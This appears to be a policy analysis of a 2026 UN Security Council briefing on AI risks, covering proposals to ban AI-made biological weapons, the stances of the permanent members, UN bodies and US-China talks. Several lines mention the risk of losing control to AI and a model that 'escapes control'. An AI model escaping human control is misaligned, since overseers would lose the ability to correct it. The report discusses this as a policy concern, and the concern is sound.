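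Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke more generally, and his reported remarks include no specific request on biological weapons. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* that he warned "we could lose control of the future to AI" and said the industry must not accept too much technological risk for the sake of the benefits. He also argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

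Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, defended open models as a way to spread power more evenly. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents that summer because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. This is a good argument for open models in cybersecurity, where a defender can act on a model's answer within minutes, but a weaker one in biology, because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture even if scientists can freely use the model that designed it.

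The fourth speaker was Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. He went further than the other speakers and called for governments to license the most advanced AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

### How the permanent members replied

| Member | Position at the briefing |
|---|---|
| France | Common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI |
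| United Kingdom | Rigorous testing, government insight into companies' work and one set of global standards |
| United States | National expertise and shared best practice, with no global regulator |
| China | Better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders |
| Russia | Controls that each state sets for itself, and talks among governments by consensus |

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and compared AI with the atom, which countries also had to regulate together, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, lists biosecurity among the subjects Britain will take up when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 cannot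 make binding rules, but China, Russia and the United States all belong to it, and none of them has a formal veto there.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal attention to development and security, and said that countries should be free to choose the AI technology they want. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that any dialogue should be inclusive and take place between governments. The consensus rule has delayed the BWC talks.

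None of the five has publicly accepted or rejected Amodei's ban. The United States objected to a regulator, which a simple ban would not need, and President Trump had promised a year earlier to lead an effort to enforce the BWC. Russia prefers national controls, which are compatible with a ban that each state writes into its own law. A narrow text might therefore avoid a veto, though nobody seems to have drafted one. The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or statement as a result of the briefing.

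This fits the Council's earlier record. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a study by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council has debated AI repeatedly, issued statements and heard many warnings. The Council also held an informal dialogue on the subject on 2 September, three weeks before the chief executives spoke.

### What a ban would add to existing law

The BWC bans biological weapons however they are made, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw their manufacture by non-state actors. Making a biological weapon with AI is therefore already illegal, or should be, almost everywhere. The added effect of a new ban would depend on whose conduct it covered.

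| Conduct | Existing international law | What a ban could add |
|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI to develop a biological weapon | The BWC prohibits it for members | Little for members; a new duty for states outside the BWC that accepted the ban |
| A terrorist uses AI to design one | States must outlaw developing such weapons, and attempts to do so | A common offence that clearly covers early planning with a model |
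| A company sells a model that helps attackers, without intending to | No clear duty on the company or its government | A duty to test and safeguard such models |
| A university publishes a biological AI tool that somebody later misuses | No clear duty | A duty to assess tools before release |

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as Amodei worded it, would cover only the first two rows. It would help most in practice with the second. National laws differ on when planning becomes a crime, and a prosecutor may struggle to show that someone who spent weeks questioning a chatbot about a virus had begun an attempt. An offence shared across countries could let police act sooner, but it would have to require proof of hostile intent. Otherwise, it could catch students, novelists and the scientists who already trigger companies' filters.

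Existing law is weakest in the third and fourth rows, but agreement would also be hardest there. A company that sells a general-purpose model does not intend to make a weapon, so a ban based on purpose would not affect it. A ban based on what a model can do would need an agreed threshold, and governments have not managed to set one even in their own laws. This ban would also have to apply to open-weight models, which countries such as China value highly.

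Compliance would be very hard to check. A state's prompts to a model on its own computers would look the same from outside whether it was complying fully or running a secret programme. Companies can monitor their customers, but they are unlikely to see what a military laboratory does with a model it has downloaded.

A separate treaty against making biological weapons with AI would also create a legal risk. A state could later argue that the BWC had never covered this, since otherwise nobody would have needed a new treaty. Drafters could avoid this by stating that they are confirming existing law. Article I of the BWC does not list use among the banned activities, so in 1996 a Review Conference recorded that any use would in effect violate it. The 2027 conference could likewise record that Article I covers weapons developed with AI. This would be the easiest form of Amodei's ban to adopt,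 although a single objection could block it.

The Security Council could act faster by adopting a resolution, modelled on 1540, requiring states to make developers test their most capable models for biological misuse. This would cover the third row of the table and bind every country at once. It would also revive the objection several governments raised in 2004, that 15 states were making law for all the others. Four of the five permanent members would probably want changes to suit their own AI industries, and the United States would almost certainly veto anything that looked like international regulation of its companies.

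The best argument for a narrow ban is that rival governments find it easier to work together after they have agreed on something, and almost none of them would defend AI-made biological weapons. But a promise this easy to make changes very little unless it comes with tests, reporting or legal help for poorer countries.

### The Assembly's panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence about AI's benefits and risks but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where all governments can discuss what to do, with companies and other groups taking part. The Assembly limited both to non-military matters, so the panel can probably study a terrorist's use of a chatbot but not a state's secret weapons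 programme.

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, two days before the Council's briefing. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the brief and urged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. The panel will need their help on biology, because the most informative test results are confidential. It can also build on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led and which covers biological misuse in some detail. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue appears to have proposed a specific measure on biological weapons.

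On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to establish an international framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He raised the idea at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating them. He mentioned the life sciences as one field where AI can amplify risks, but spent more time on autonomous weapons and false information.

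On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The text backs the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the countries that took part voted for it, a weak result after the unanimity of 2025. The United States and the European Union both objected, but the EU has the strictest AI law of any large economy, so the vote is not a count of the governments that oppose international AI rules as such.

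### Proposals for a new institution or treaty

Some governments want to go beyond panels and dialogues. In September, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but none of the Security Council's permanent members.

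The call does not mention biology, but its last idea would suit biology well and resembles Raj Panjabi's proposal to agree in advance on signals that trigger action. If trials showed that novices with a new model could do work that previously needed expert judgement, the institution would call governments together within days instead of waiting for a yearly meeting. Someone would first have to define the threshold, and companies or national testers would have to report that a model had crossed it.

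In Singapore's statement to the General Assembly on 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan listed the danger that rogue actors could use AI to create biological weapons. He said governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, leaving details to later agreements. The word "proposes" in the headline is slightly too strong, because he said only that governments should explore the idea.

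According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Balakrishnan suggested starting with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and rapid reporting of serious incidents across borders. That order makes sense for biology because binding rules can take years to come into force. The UN's framework convention on climate change dates from 1992, but its first binding targets for cutting emissions did not take effect until 2005. Comparable tests could begin much sooner, because British and American testers have already examined models together.

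### The American objection and the question of access

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council a fuller reason: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He urged international bodies to help countries build their own expertise.

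Kratsios's argument has some merit. The UN has no laboratory that can test an AI model, and the American and British testing bodies took years to recruit their staff. A central regulator that worked by consensus might also become as slow as the BWC, and its rules could be out of date by the time they applied. But the argument supports building expertise before making rules, not refusing them permanently. It also fits biological attacks poorly, because an epidemic that started in a country with no AI testers would still reach the United States, and American companies sell their models in most of the world. Washington once accepted a middle way in Resolution 1540, under which the UN sets a duty and each state carries it out through its own law.

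Many developing countries have had a different worry, that talk of safety might be a way to deny them a powerful technology. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, helped to negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that governments adopted in 2024. She told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that some of these countries raised the question with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. Under that treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons and the others promise not to acquire them. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety.

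For biology this suspicion has some basis. Proposals for managed access would let a developer decide which institutions can use a biological AI tool, and a company in California may not know of a good laboratory in a poor country. Export controls could also shut out such laboratories. The dispute closely resembles the one over cooperation in the BWC. Poorer countries would have more reason to support new limits if an international body could vouch for their scientists, or if richer countries paid for the tests and DNA screening that the limits require. At the General Assembly, President Macron of France argued that every region should develop its own models and be able to audit the ones it uses. That would reduce dependence on a few companies, but it would also increase the number of developers whose safeguards need checking.

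### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that build the strongest AI models. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September, officials from the two countries discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that become national security matters, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

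The United States announced the results on 25 September. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on regular talks, which the United States calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but neither government appears to have announced any results, on biology or anything else, by the end of that month.

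An incident channel suits a cyberattack or a model that escapes control, because a company can usually see quickly that AI is responsible. After a biological attack, investigators might need months to establish that. The channel could be more useful before an attack. If American testers found that an openly released Chinese model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, they could warn Beijing privately, and the developer might at least strengthen the safeguards in its next version. Each side would have to trust that the other was not inventing dangers to hold back a competitor.

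DNA screening would be an easier subject to start with, since China has many of the world's DNA suppliers and the United States has just adopted a detailed screening policy. The two governments could compare their lists of sequences of concern, test whether suppliers in both countries catch orders for them, and warn each other about customers whose orders a supplier has refused. None of this would require either side to reveal how its AI models work.
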